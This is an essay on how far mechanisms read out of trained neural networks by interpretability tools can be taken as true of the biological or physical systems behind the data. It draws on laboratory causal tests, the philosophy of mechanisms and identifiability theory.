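# When a Mechanism Found Inside a Trained Model Is True of the World

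## What it means to read a mechanism out of a trained model

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Scientists now train such networks on gene activity, DNA and protein sequences, brain recordings and the positions of planets. Many of these networks predict well, but nobody wrote down the rules they follow, so anyone who wants the rules has to work them out from the trained network. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal.

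Some researchers go further and present what they found as a mechanism of nature. A mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon, as when a protein switches on a gene by binding a stretch of DNA. A claim about a network and a claim about a cell need different evidence, so it helps to have a term for each. A description is *faithful to the model* if it is correct about how the trained network computes its output. It is *true of the world* if its parts and causal links exist in the system that produced the data.

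### From the world to the reading

Scientists measure a system in the world, a model is trained on those measurements, and a researcher interprets the model. Any conclusion about the system drawn from that interpretation relies on all three steps, and each can fail separately.

What a model learns depends partly on how its data were measured. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, discusses Deep Patient, a network that predicts future illness from medical records. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy to predict. Its developers suspected that the frequency of diabetes tests carried little information, because doctors run them at routine check-ups. Sullivan infers that the model partly tracked doctors' decisions to order tests. Medical records describe what doctors do as well as what patients have, so even a perfect model of the records,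 interpreted without error, would partly describe doctors' behavior.

During training, a model can learn to fit the data through a process quite unlike the one that produced them. Sharkey and colleagues cite image classifiers that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them, and a small network that performs modular addition (adding as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 gives 2) using a Fourier transform, a decomposition into waves, where a person would simply add and carry. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue in *From Observation to Insight* that disappointing results arise largely because many accurate models contain no genuine mechanism to find, and less because models are hard to interpret.

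The reading can also be wrong about the model. In one experiment that Sharkey and colleagues describe, people looked at the sentences that most strongly activated a direction inside BERT, a language model, and said what the direction stood for. Their answers changed greatly depending on which collection of text the sentences came from. People seem to find plausible labels easily, even for directions that an experimenter picks arbitrarily.

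Predictive accuracy checks only the training link, and only partly. It shows that the model fits data gathered in the same way as the training data.

### The tools

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A *feature* is a direction or unit in those activations that responds to one describable thing, such as a binding site in a protein. Most single units respond to several unrelated things, so researchers can't simply read features off one unit at a time. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network can hold more features than it has dimensions if each feature is rarely active. Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field still lacks a satisfactory formal definition of a feature.

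The *sparse autoencoder* is the most popular tool for finding features. It is a second, smaller network trained to reconstruct the activations accurately as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. The reconstruction loses some information, which may include part of the mechanism. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, the language model did only as well as one trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

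A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a given computation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that studying the connections between neurons can reveal meaningful algorithms in the weights. Researchers usually judge a circuit by how closely it reproduces the whole network's behaviour on a task, and whether it includes unnecessary parts or omits any that matter. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a circuit can match the network's average performance on a task but still poorly describe how the network handles individual inputs.

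A *probe* is a simple predictor trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. If a probe can recover a cell's type from a gene model's activations, those activations contain information about cell type, but the model may not use it. Language models encode grammatical properties that their task does not require, and a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the probed information affects the output. A probe is also limited to what its designer thought to look for.

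*Ablation* tests whether the network uses a component. The researcher switches the component off, typically by setting it to zero or to its average value, and measures how the output changes. This is a real experiment, but on the network rather than the world, and even as evidence about the network it has limits. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare it with work on zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing one brain region stops the song at once, while permanently destroying the same region disrupts the song only for a while. The sudden silencing upsets other regions downstream. Language models have the opposite problem, since later components can partly make up for an ablated one. An ablation can therefore show that a component matters without showing what it does.

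### The bystander gene

Suppose a regulator gene drives a disease and also switches on a second gene, the bystander, which has no effect on the disease. Across patients, the bystander is active when the disease is severe. A researcher trains a model on data that don't include the regulator, and the model predicts severity from the bystander.

Suppose the regulator's activity R varies around zero with variance 1. The bystander's activity is B = R + noise, where the noise has variance 0.25, and the severity of the disease is D = R + independent noise. The best linear prediction of D from B is then 0.8 × B, because the covariance of B and D is 1 and the variance of B is 1.25. In a cell where B is 2, the model predicts a severity of 1.6. If we ablate the feature that carries B by setting it to its average of zero, the prediction falls to zero. The reading "this model computes severity from the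 bystander" passes this test and is faithful to the model.

Silencing the bystander in the cell itself would not change the disease, because severity is still R plus noise and does not depend on B. The reading is therefore false as an account of the disease. Testing the model on new patients would not have exposed the error either, because the same regulator is at work in them and the prediction stays accurate.

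Measuring the regulator as well may not help much if the measurement is noisy. With an exact measurement, the best linear model puts all its weight on the regulator. But if the instrument adds noise of variance 1 to the regulator's reading, the best weights are about 0.67 for the bystander and 0.17 for the regulator. A researcher who ranked the genes by their importance to this model would be right about the model, but would put the harmless bystander first, with four times the regulator's weight.

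### Microscope AI

The hope of learning science by looking inside a network owes much to Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher. In an essay on visualising networks, he compared the method to a telescope, through which the observer learns something about the instrument but, more remarkably, learns about the stars. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described the idea more fully in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which he offered as his own interpretation of Olah's thinking. The motive was safety, since AI systems that act in the world seemed dangerous and a "microscope AI" would not act. People would train a model to predict, look inside it, and use what they learned to make their own decisions. The post contrasts Google Translate, which supplies translations, with an imagined interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in it. According to Hubinger, Olah doubted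 that microscope AI could compete with agents.

A year later, Hubinger reduced the proposal to two steps in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). The first is to train a predictive model on the data of interest, using transparency tools to verify that it performs no optimisation of its own. The second is to use the same tools to find out what the model learned about the data.

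Both versions are claims about data. Olah writes that "understanding your model has to imply understanding the data it works on", and the bystander gene is not a counterexample, because someone who reads the model correctly does learn that the gene and the disease occur together in the data. The telescope comparison suggests that a model can also reveal the causes behind the data. An astronomer can reason from an image back to a star because optics explains how lenses form images, but for most trained networks we have no comparable theory that would let us infer those causes from the weights.

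Sharkey and colleagues make the usual optimistic argument that if an AI system outperforms the tools people have designed for a scientific field, it probably represents something about the world that people do not yet know. That seems right, but what it represents may be a new bystander, something that correlates with the outcome without causing it. One of their success stories avoids this problem. Researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a game-playing program, and taught them to top grandmasters. The rules of chess are complete and known, so there is no hidden cause for the program to miss.

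In January 2026 Goodfire, an interpretability company, described its study of Pleiades, a model of chemical marks on DNA that its developer, Prima Mente, had adapted to detect Alzheimer's disease from blood samples. Goodfire found that the model's decisions depended mainly on the lengths of DNA fragments in the blood. It built a simple classifier based on that finding, which generalised better to an independent group of patients than the classes of biomarker reported earlier. On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large network trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks). Testing on independent patients is the right way to validate a diagnostic marker, but it does not show whether anything about fragment length contributes to the disease, since a marker can predict a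 disease well without contributing to it.

### Earlier statements of the distinction

Several authors have separated the model from the world, and they have not all drawn the line in the same place.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) addresses the question in its title using Shapley values, which divide credit for a prediction among the inputs. The method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the average change it makes to the expected output. The result depends on what one assumes about the inputs not yet added. The "interventional" version fills them in independently of the known inputs, while the "observational" version fills them in based on what the known inputs imply, which spreads credit to correlated inputs. In a model of five-year mortality fitted to health records of 25,535 people, the observational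 version gave credit to body mass index, which the model did not use.

Chen and colleagues argue that whether that is a defect depends on the purpose. For a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what would change the bank's decision, the interventional version did much better at lowering the predicted risk of default. For the biology case, they used real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Ranking genes by observational credit recovered more of the 40 true causes than ranking by interventional credit.

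An attribution that is "true to the data" can still fail to be true of the world. When the model predicts severity as 0.8 × B and the regulator and bystander both have a value of 2 in a cell, the interventional method gives the bystander all 1.6 units of credit. The observational method gives each gene 0.8, so the regulator makes the shortlist, but the bystander stays on it with an equal score. The scores also don't show how the two genes are related. A calculation in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows that observational credit for two correlated inputs is the same whether one causes the other, a third variable causes both, or each influences the other. Chen and colleagues wanted to rank genes for further testing, and a longer list that includes the true causes is an improvement for that purpose.

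Sullivan asks whether an opaque model can give any understanding of the world. Her answer depends on what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Her "link" covers both measurement and training in the chain above. Her example is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard, on which coins of two kinds move whenever fewer than 30% of their neighbours are of their own kind, and the board ends up segregated. The checkerboard shows how segregation could arise, but it did not show how segregation actually arises in any city until later surveys supplied limited evidence that people's preferences influence where they move.

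Sullivan then compares equally opaque networks. One classifies skin lesions from photographs, and it can add to understanding because dermatologists already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer. Another guessed sexual orientation from dating-site portraits, and its developers took its accuracy as support for a theory about hormones before birth. Sullivan argues that it gives no such support, since much of what it picked up was grooming and the conventions of profile pictures. If she is right, learning how a model works does not by itself remove the main obstacle to understanding, though it can expose a bad link between the model and the world. Sullivan accepts that researchers need a rough idea of what a model responds to, if only to rule out a wolf detector that responds to snow. In the continuing debate, *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen 2026) treats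 machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe observed regularities without deriving them from underlying causes.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines precisely what makes an explanation faithful to a model. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily* faithful, over some distribution of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it implies at each layer closely match the model's activations. "Add and carry" describes the outputs of the modular-addition network perfectly but is not explanatorily faithful, because the network works with waves. The paper also gives a reason to expect a model to reflect the world to some extent, which is that training data inherit structure from nature and a model generalises to the extent that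 it captures that structure. But the correlation between the bystander and the disease is also part of that structure. Explanatory faithfulness is also relative to a distribution of inputs, and silencing a gene can produce cells unlike any in the training data, so an explanation that is faithful on the training data may not be faithful on those cells.

In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) say that interpretability concerns a model's structure, and explainability concerns whether one can map that structure onto knowledge of the field. Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable with a wildly wrong gravitational constant. They hold that a discovery needs both. Explainability is still weaker than being true of the world, since a researcher can match a feature to a textbook concept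 by mistake, and a really new mechanism has no textbook entry to match.

Hu and colleagues state most directly that a mechanism found in a model is first of all a source of hypotheses about the world, and that showing it exists in the world takes evidence from outside the model. What biologists accept as such evidence depends on laboratory practice.

### When the data allow only one answer

A prior question is whether the data could have settled the matter at all. Suppose a scientist has only measurements of the bystander and the disease in undisturbed cells, and the two rise and fall together. The bystander could cause the disease, the disease could switch on the bystander, or an unmeasured regulator could cause both. With suitable parameter values, all three accounts fit the measurements equally well. Measuring more cells of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the correlation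 but would not show which account is true. Accounts that the data cannot distinguish form an equivalence class.

A mechanism is *identifiable* when the data and the stated assumptions allow only one answer, apart from specified differences that don't matter, such as the units of measurement. Identifiability can be defined mathematically, but this informal definition is enough to show why the kind of data can matter more than the amount. For example, an experiment that silences the bystander and finds no change in the disease rules out the first account, but not the other two.

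Hu and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders do not yield a unique set of features. Two autoencoders trained separately on the same activations can return different individual features, even when the broader subspaces those features occupy agree. So even if a description fits the network well, another built from different parts might fit it just as well.

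## What biologists require of a claim about a mechanism

Biologists rarely accept a mechanism on the basis of one experiment. They keep running experiments, choosing each one because a rival explanation predicts a different result, until no serious rival remains. Suppose the only evidence that a protein, factor A, switches on gene B is *co-expression*, meaning that B tends to be active in cells that contain a lot of A. A might switch on B, B might switch on A, or something else might drive both.

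### Testing whether factor A switches on gene B

A *loss-of-function* experiment removes A, usually by deleting or silencing the gene that encodes it, and measures B. If B becomes inactive, its activity depended on A in those cells. This is evidence against B driving A, or a third factor driving both, because in either case B should stay active without A. But removing A may also have made the cells sick. If they need A to survive, its loss will disturb hundreds of genes, including B.

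A *gain-of-function* experiment adds A to cells that normally lack it, or raises its level. If B then switches on, A is probably doing more than keeping the cell healthy. Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, explain the difference with a car. Petrol is *permissive*, because the car needs it but goes no faster on a full tank than on half. The accelerator is *instructive*, because pressing it harder makes the car go faster. The car won't run if either is missing, so loss of function alone can't tell them apart.

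Silencing tools sometimes act on the wrong gene. In a *rescue* experiment, the researcher puts A back into cells that have lost it, in a form that the silencing tool does not recognise. If B recovers, the loss of A was responsible, not accidental damage elsewhere. The researcher can also put back a version of A with one part disabled. If A cannot restore B without the part that binds DNA, A probably has to bind DNA to affect B.

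Gain-of-function experiments often produce far more of a protein than a cell normally contains. At fifty times its normal level, a protein may act on genes that it would not otherwise affect. Researchers therefore vary the *dose*, changing A in small steps within its natural range and checking that B changes with it. *Timing* helps test another explanation, that A switches on a third gene, C, whose protein then switches on B. Making a new protein takes time. If B's RNA rises within minutes of A becoming active, or rises even after a drug has blocked all protein production, then newly made C protein cannot be the intermediate, though a protein already in the cell still could be.

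*Double mutants*, which here are cells that lack two factors, help biologists order the steps of a pathway. Suppose B is inactive in cells without A but permanently active in cells without another factor, D. At least two simple pathways could produce this pattern. D might inhibit A, which activates B, or A might inhibit D, which inhibits B, so that A activates B only indirectly. Cells that lack both A and D distinguish these pathways. In the first, B will be inactive because there is no A to activate it. In the second, B will be active because there is no D to inhibit it. However, B could also be inactive because A and D act on it separately, and it is active only when A is present and D is absent.

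A researcher can look for direct *physical contact* by using a chemical to fix proteins to the DNA they are touching, pulling out A with an antibody, and sequencing the DNA that comes with it. Finding A at B's control region makes a direct effect plausible, but A may be attached to the DNA only through another protein, or may have no effect there. A stronger test is to leave A intact and change the few letters of DNA near B that A recognises. If B no longer responds to A, A's effect depends on that site. Researchers can test a motif read from a DNA-sequence model in much the same way.

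Every method also has faults that repetition won't reveal. An antibody that sticks to the wrong protein will do so every time. Researchers therefore look for *confirmation by an independent method*, because two methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to fail in the same way. For example, they might silence A's gene in one experiment and block the A protein with a drug in another, or measure B's protein as well as its RNA.

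### What counts as a mechanism

Philosophers of science have tried to say what a successful series of tests like this establishes. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing condition. Entities are things such as proteins, and activities are what they do, such as binding. A description of a mechanism needs both, because an entity such as penicillin makes pneumonia disappear by what it does, not merely by being there.

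Under this definition, a mechanism drawn as A → C → B is incomplete until someone can explain what activity each arrow stands for. Loss of function can justify drawing an arrow from A to B, but identifying the activity takes something like the contact experiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), many philosophers now leave "regular" out of the definition, to allow for mechanisms that work erratically or only once.

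Predicting an effect, identifying its cause and finding the mechanism that connects them are three different achievements. A falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). A randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, 2023). How much detail an account of a mechanism needs is disputed. The Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse gave a role to channels opening and closing in the cell membrane but did not specify the molecular machinery, so the philosopher Carl Craver classes it as a mechanism sketch. His critics reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation, or at least do it no harm. On either view, if a network correctly identifies A as a cause of B, that result is worth knowing even if the network has not yet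 identified the mechanism.

Most of the thousands of parts in a cell have nothing to do with any given process. Craver's test for which parts belong to a mechanism is *mutual manipulability*. A part is a component if it lies inside the system, changing it changes the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole changes it. For example, if blocking part A of a cell weakens the cell's response to heat, and heating the cell activates A, then A is a component of the mechanism behind that response. The bystander gene would fail this test because silencing it doesn't affect the disease, even though triggering the disease through its regulator changes the bystander's activity.

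The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes problems with the test. Craver offered it only as a sufficient condition, so a part that fails may still belong to the mechanism. A part is also not separate from the whole that contains it, so nobody can change the cell's response while holding all its components fixed, and standard theories of causal intervention require that kind of independence. In 2021 Craver and two co-authors recast mutual manipulability as a way of gathering evidence, and proposed that something is a component because it lies causally between the mechanism's input and its output. This more modest role for the test seems sensible, and it doesn't change the experiments.

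A *how-possibly* account describes parts that could produce a phenomenon, and a *how-actually* account describes the parts that do. The same circuit diagram can be a how-actually account of a trained network but only a how-possibly account of the cell whose data trained it. Further work on the network will not change that, because a how-actually account of the cell depends on how the cell itself produces the phenomenon.

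In 2011 David Kaplan and Craver made this a requirement for explanatory models in neuroscience. The variables in the model must correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the real mechanism, and the dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among the real components. The model that predicts disease severity as 0.8 times the bystander's activity meets only the first condition, because its variable corresponds to a real gene but that gene does not affect the disease. Likewise, a researcher who matches a network's features to known binding sites or cell types has met the first condition, but still has to show that the links between the features match causal links in the cell.

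Kaplan and Craver allow a model to omit details and simplify, as long as it conveys something about the underlying causal structure. How accurate it has to be depends on its intended use. Philosophers still disagree about whether the requirement to convey causal structure suits highly abstract models, which explain a pattern by constraints that many different arrangements of parts would share.

### Where the laboratory tests can mislead

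Biological systems often have backups. Suppose a close relative of A, called A2, also switches on B, so that B is active if either is present. Removing just one of them changes nothing, and B becomes inactive only in a cell that lacks both. If B instead needs both A and a partner, removing A silences B, but adding A to a cell without the partner has no effect. So a gene with a real role can pass the gain-of-function test and fail the loss-of-function test, or the reverse.

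Researchers who suspect that two genes are redundant can remove both at once, but they need a reason to suspect that pair. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs, and even large gene-silencing screens mostly silence one gene at a time.

Cells and brains also adapt to damage. Anderson and Sternberg note that an animal may take days or weeks to recover from surgery or from the destruction of a group of cells, and in that time other parts can take over. Several studies have found that quickly and reversibly switching off a brain structure has effects that destroying it does not. Anderson and Sternberg conclude that a lesion with no effect shows only that the structure is not essential. So if a model identifies A as a regulator of B and silencing A does not change B, the model may be wrong, or the cell may have another way to regulate B.

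Some biologists think the language of these claims is itself a problem. Geneticists routinely call a gene "necessary and sufficient" for a process when removing the gene stops the process and adding it starts the process. Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018) argued that this misuses a phrase from logic. Having four equal sides and four equal angles is necessary and sufficient for being a square, because every square has those properties and anything that has them is a square. The two gene experiments don't establish a relationship that strong. Yoshihara and Yoshihara proposed "indispensable" and "inducing" instead. Nature ran an editorial on the proposal, *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018).

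Anderson and Sternberg reply that geneticists use the phrase as shorthand for the results of two experiments under different conditions, and that everyone in the field knows this. They seem right that the choice of words matters little. But they concede the more substantial point that when activating a population of neurons triggers a behaviour and inhibiting the same population stops it, different cells within the population may be responsible for the two results. The same could happen when a researcher amplifies and then ablates a large set of components in a network.

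Grace Lindsay raises a related concern about complex systems such as the brain in her essay for The Transmitter, *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited…*. Activating a brainstem structure may be "sufficient" to make a mouse cry out, but only if the mouse has lungs and vocal cords and the circuits between the structure and the voice are in a suitable state. Experimenters usually cannot observe that state, so another laboratory with a slightly different set-up may reach a different conclusion even if neither made a mistake. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer and colleagues, 2017) adds that different circuits can produce the same behaviour and one circuit can produce several behaviours, so manipulation alone will not give a full understanding.

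These are reasons to run more experiments, not to go back to correlations. Anderson and Sternberg recall that researchers on the body clock spent years studying genes and proteins whose levels rose and fell each day only because the clock drove them. The breakthrough came when Konopka and Benzer discovered the *per* genes, which are central to the clock. Anderson and Sternberg allow that some sciences manage without interventions, since astronomers established the laws of planetary motion without adding or removing a planet. But biological systems have far more interacting parts, and many of them vary together.

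### The radio and the microprocessor

A harder criticism is that the tests could all work as intended and still not produce understanding. Lazebnik (2002) argued this in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* by imagining biologists who try to understand a radio by firing metal particles at many identical ones from close range and recording which damaged components go with which faults. The resulting catalogue might be correct in every entry but of little help in repairing a broken radio, which was Lazebnik's standard for understanding one.

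In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to data from a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I, whose workings engineers understand completely. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. Enthusiasts had earlier photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring, so the state of all 3,510 transistors could be simulated.

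In their lesion study, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each permanently on rather than removing it, and checked whether each game still got far enough to draw its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while another 200 each stopped two and 186 each stopped only one. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that any program might use, so a neuroscientist would be wrong to call a transistor that only Donkey Kong needed a "Donkey Kong transistor."

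The other methods gave similar results. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as a neuron in the visual system might, but the five shown in the paper had no direct role in setting brightness. A clustering method sorted the transistors in the wiring diagram into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. Average activity across regions of the chip showed brain-like rhythms, which were by-products of the computation.

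Two of the methods gave partly correct results. Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another, correctly indicated that the registers (small stores of working data) affect the accumulator, where the chip holds results. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Compressing the activity of all the transistors into six components worked better. When Jonas and Kording compared these components with 25 known signals, some closely followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The matches were real but revealed little about how the chip processes information.

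That last result should worry anyone who uses sparse autoencoders, which also break activity down into components that researchers match to familiar quantities. Researchers can correctly match a component to an important quantity and still not know how the system works. More data would not have helped Jonas and Kording, who could already record everything.

The study has limits as a test of biologists' methods. Jonas and Kording readily admit that a chip is not a brain, and they tried each method more or less on its own, in what they call a naive way. Biologists would follow up a supposed Donkey Kong transistor, and testing it on a few more games might well be enough to refute the idea. Jonas and Kording say that lesions would have been more informative if they could have controlled exactly what code the chip was running, for example by making it repeat a single arithmetic operation. They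 also say that knowing in advance that processors contain adders would have helped, because they could then have looked for one. So the study is strong evidence against inferring a mechanism from any single analysis, but much weaker evidence against a planned series of experiments that each test a particular rival explanation.

### Principles for inferring mechanisms from networks

Hu and colleagues try to bring this kind of discipline to neural networks. They start from the premise that every conclusion depends on how the researcher measured it. In *activation patching*, for example, a researcher runs a network on a corrupted input, copies in some activations from a run on the original input, and sees how far the output recovers. The result can depend on how the researcher corrupts the input and scores the output.

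They then give five principles. First, researchers should treat their choice of unit (a neuron, a feature, a circuit) as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, experimenters could still decode the details of a task from a population of neurons after excluding every neuron that was individually selective for those details. Someone who studied only the selective neurons would have missed this. Researchers should also show that the system uses the information they have found. Category information is available across much of the human visual system, but only some of it predicts how people categorise what they see.

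The third principle separates causal relevance from causal role. In the zebra finch experiments mentioned earlier, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted the song at once, but birds that permanently lost the region recovered their song, as a second region downstream regained its function within days. Both were competent loss-of-function experiments, but a researcher who had run only one would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion. Hu and colleagues propose stating what operation a component performs and working out in advance which downstream quantities should change when it is disturbed, when they should change, and which should stay the same.

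The fourth principle concerns how the parts fit together, which can remain unclear even when the role of each part is known. While a mouse waits to move, activity in a motor region on each side of its brain predicts the coming movement. Experimenters briefly silenced one side, which disrupted its activity, but the activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. This suggests that either side can hold the plan and that each can restore the other, which the experimenters could not have shown by silencing only one side. The fifth principle is to look for what stays the same across training runs, tasks and model sizes, and to reconsider the choice of unit if the stable pattern is at another level.

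All five principles concern faithfulness to the model. A researcher could satisfy all of them for the network that predicts severity from the bystander gene, and would then have an accurate account of a network that is wrong about the disease. Hu and colleagues accept this. They ask researchers to test a mechanism's predictions about the world with new data, measurements or interventions, independently of the interpretability analysis and, where possible, of the model itself. Their paper sets out principles without following a case through to a laboratory result, so it leaves open how much outside evidence is enough. The tests on factor A and gene B show roughly what a biologist would ask for.

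Most of those tests have counterparts that researchers can run inside a network. In *steering*, for example, the researcher artificially strengthens a feature and watches the output. These tests are quick and cheap, but they all test only the network itself.

| Evidence from the laboratory | Counterpart inside a model | What the counterpart leaves unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Co-expression: A and B are active in the same cells | A probe recovers a quantity from the activations | Whether the network uses that quantity at all |
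| Loss of function: remove A and measure B | Ablate a component and measure the output | What the component does, since later components may compensate, and whether removing the real gene would have any effect |
| Gain of function: add A and measure B | Steer by strengthening a feature | Whether the feature ever reaches that strength on real inputs, and whether the cell would respond as the network does |
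| Rescue: put A back and see whether B recovers | Patch original activations into a run on a corrupted input | Whether the result would survive a different way of corrupting the input or scoring the output |
| Dose and timing: vary A in steps and follow B over time | Scale a feature in steps and follow the effect from layer to layer | The order of events in the cell, since layers give only the order of calculation |
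| Double mutants: remove A and D separately and together | Ablate two components separately and together | Whether the cell's pathway has the same order as the network's |
| Physical contact: show that A binds near B and that B's response depends on the site | Trace the weights that connect one component to another | Whether the molecules touch, since a strong weight may reflect only a correlation |
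| Independent method: repeat with a different tool | Retrain from a new random start, or apply a second interpretability method | Whether the agreement comes from a bias in the shared training data |

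## Proofs that observation alone leaves many mechanisms possible

Most of the laboratory tests for factor A involve disturbing the cell, but many scientific models are trained only on measurements of undisturbed systems. Statisticians have proved many results about what can be inferred from such measurements. These proofs assume unlimited data and a perfect fit, so researchers can infer less in a real study.

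### Identifiability and equivalence classes

A statistical model is a set of candidate accounts of where the data came from. Call one such account θ, and write P_θ for the probability distribution it implies, meaning how often each combination of measurements would turn up in an endless supply of data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, define a model as identifiable if two accounts can share a distribution only by being the same account:

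P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂

The equivalence class of θ is the set of all accounts that imply the same distribution as θ. In an identifiable model, every equivalence class has exactly one member.

Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with a computer that simulates coin tosses. It draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 produces heads as often as a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20, so no number of tosses will show which pair the programmer chose.

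The strict definition is often too demanding, so researchers decide in advance which differences are harmless, such as differences in units. They call a model identifiable *up to* those differences if the accounts in each equivalence class differ only in those ways.

### Two genes, three mechanisms

Suppose the activities of genes A and B each have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and everything follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). At least three mechanisms could produce these statistics.

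| Mechanism | Equations | Average B in cells where A happens to be 2 | Average B if an experimenter forces A to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drives B | B = 0.8A + noise of variance 0.36 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| B drives A | A = 0.8B + noise of variance 0.36 | 1.6 | 0 |
| A hidden cause H, of variance 1, drives both | A = 0.894H + noise of variance 0.2; B = 0.894H + separate noise of variance 0.2 | 1.6 | 0 |

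In the first mechanism, the variance of B is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 and its covariance with A is 0.8. The other two give the same numbers. Means, variances and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution, so the three mechanisms imply identical data. They differ only in what they predict for the experiment. Forcing A to 2 overrides whatever normally sets A, so B's average stays at zero unless A drives B.

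A network trained on a billion undisturbed cells to predict B from A would learn to multiply A by 0.8 in all three cases. An interpreter who reported this would describe the model correctly but learn nothing about which gene controls which. A preference for simple explanations doesn't help much either, because the first two mechanisms are mirror images and so equally simple.

Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that observational data can reveal the direction of an effect if the relationship is linear and the noise is not Gaussian. But the basic method assumes that the noise terms are independent of each other, and therefore that there is no hidden common cause.

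### Markov equivalence

Data on three or more measured variables can rule out some causal arrangements. Researchers draw each arrangement as a directed acyclic graph, whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. The graph determines which variables should become independent once others are known.

For three variables X, Z and Y, *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) explains that the chain X → Z → Y, the reversed chain X ← Z ← Y and the fork X ← Z → Y all make X and Y correlated overall but independent among cases with the same value of Z. In the collider X → Z ← Y, by contrast, X and Y start out independent and become dependent once Z is known. For example, if either smoke or steam can set off an alarm, once the alarm has sounded, ruling out steam makes smoke more likely.

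Verma and Pearl (1990), in *On the Equivalence of Causal Models*, proved that this example generalises. Two graphs imply the same independences if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose two causes have no direct link. Such graphs are called *Markov equivalent*. Observation cannot distinguish them unless one restricts the kinds of function that connect causes to effects, as *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) notes.

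Even if a researcher measured the regulator exactly, observational data would not settle whether the bystander gene causes the disease. The true graph is the fork bystander ← regulator → disease, which is Markov equivalent to the chain bystander → regulator → disease. The chain fits the same data perfectly if the regulator equals 0.8 times the bystander plus noise of variance 0.2. Measuring the regulator does give evidence against a direct arrow from the bystander to the disease. But if an experimenter raised the bystander to 2, expected severity would stay at 0 under the fork and rise to 1.6 under the chain.

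### Rotating hidden causes

So far, most of the candidate causes have been measured variables. A researcher who trains a network on thousands of gene readings often hopes to find a few latent variables behind them, such as a stress response or a growth programme.

In the simplest version, the latent variables Z are independent, each follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the measurements are weighted sums of them. Write this as X = MZ, where the matrix M holds the weights. Now let Q be any rotation. Since Q⁻¹ undoes Q,

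X = MZ = (MQ⁻¹)(QZ)

The rotated variables QZ are also Gaussian, and their covariance matrix is QQᵀ, which is the identity matrix because Q is a rotation. So they are also independent, with variance 1. The latents QZ with weights MQ⁻¹ explain the data as well as the original latents Z with weights M.

If the true latents are stress and growth, a rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with (stress + growth)/√2 and (growth − stress)/√2. Both pairs reproduce every measurement. But a drug that blocks only the stress response changes one latent in the true pair and both in the rotated pair. Ten measurements also have only 55 distinct variances and covariances, which are too few to determine the 100 entries of M.

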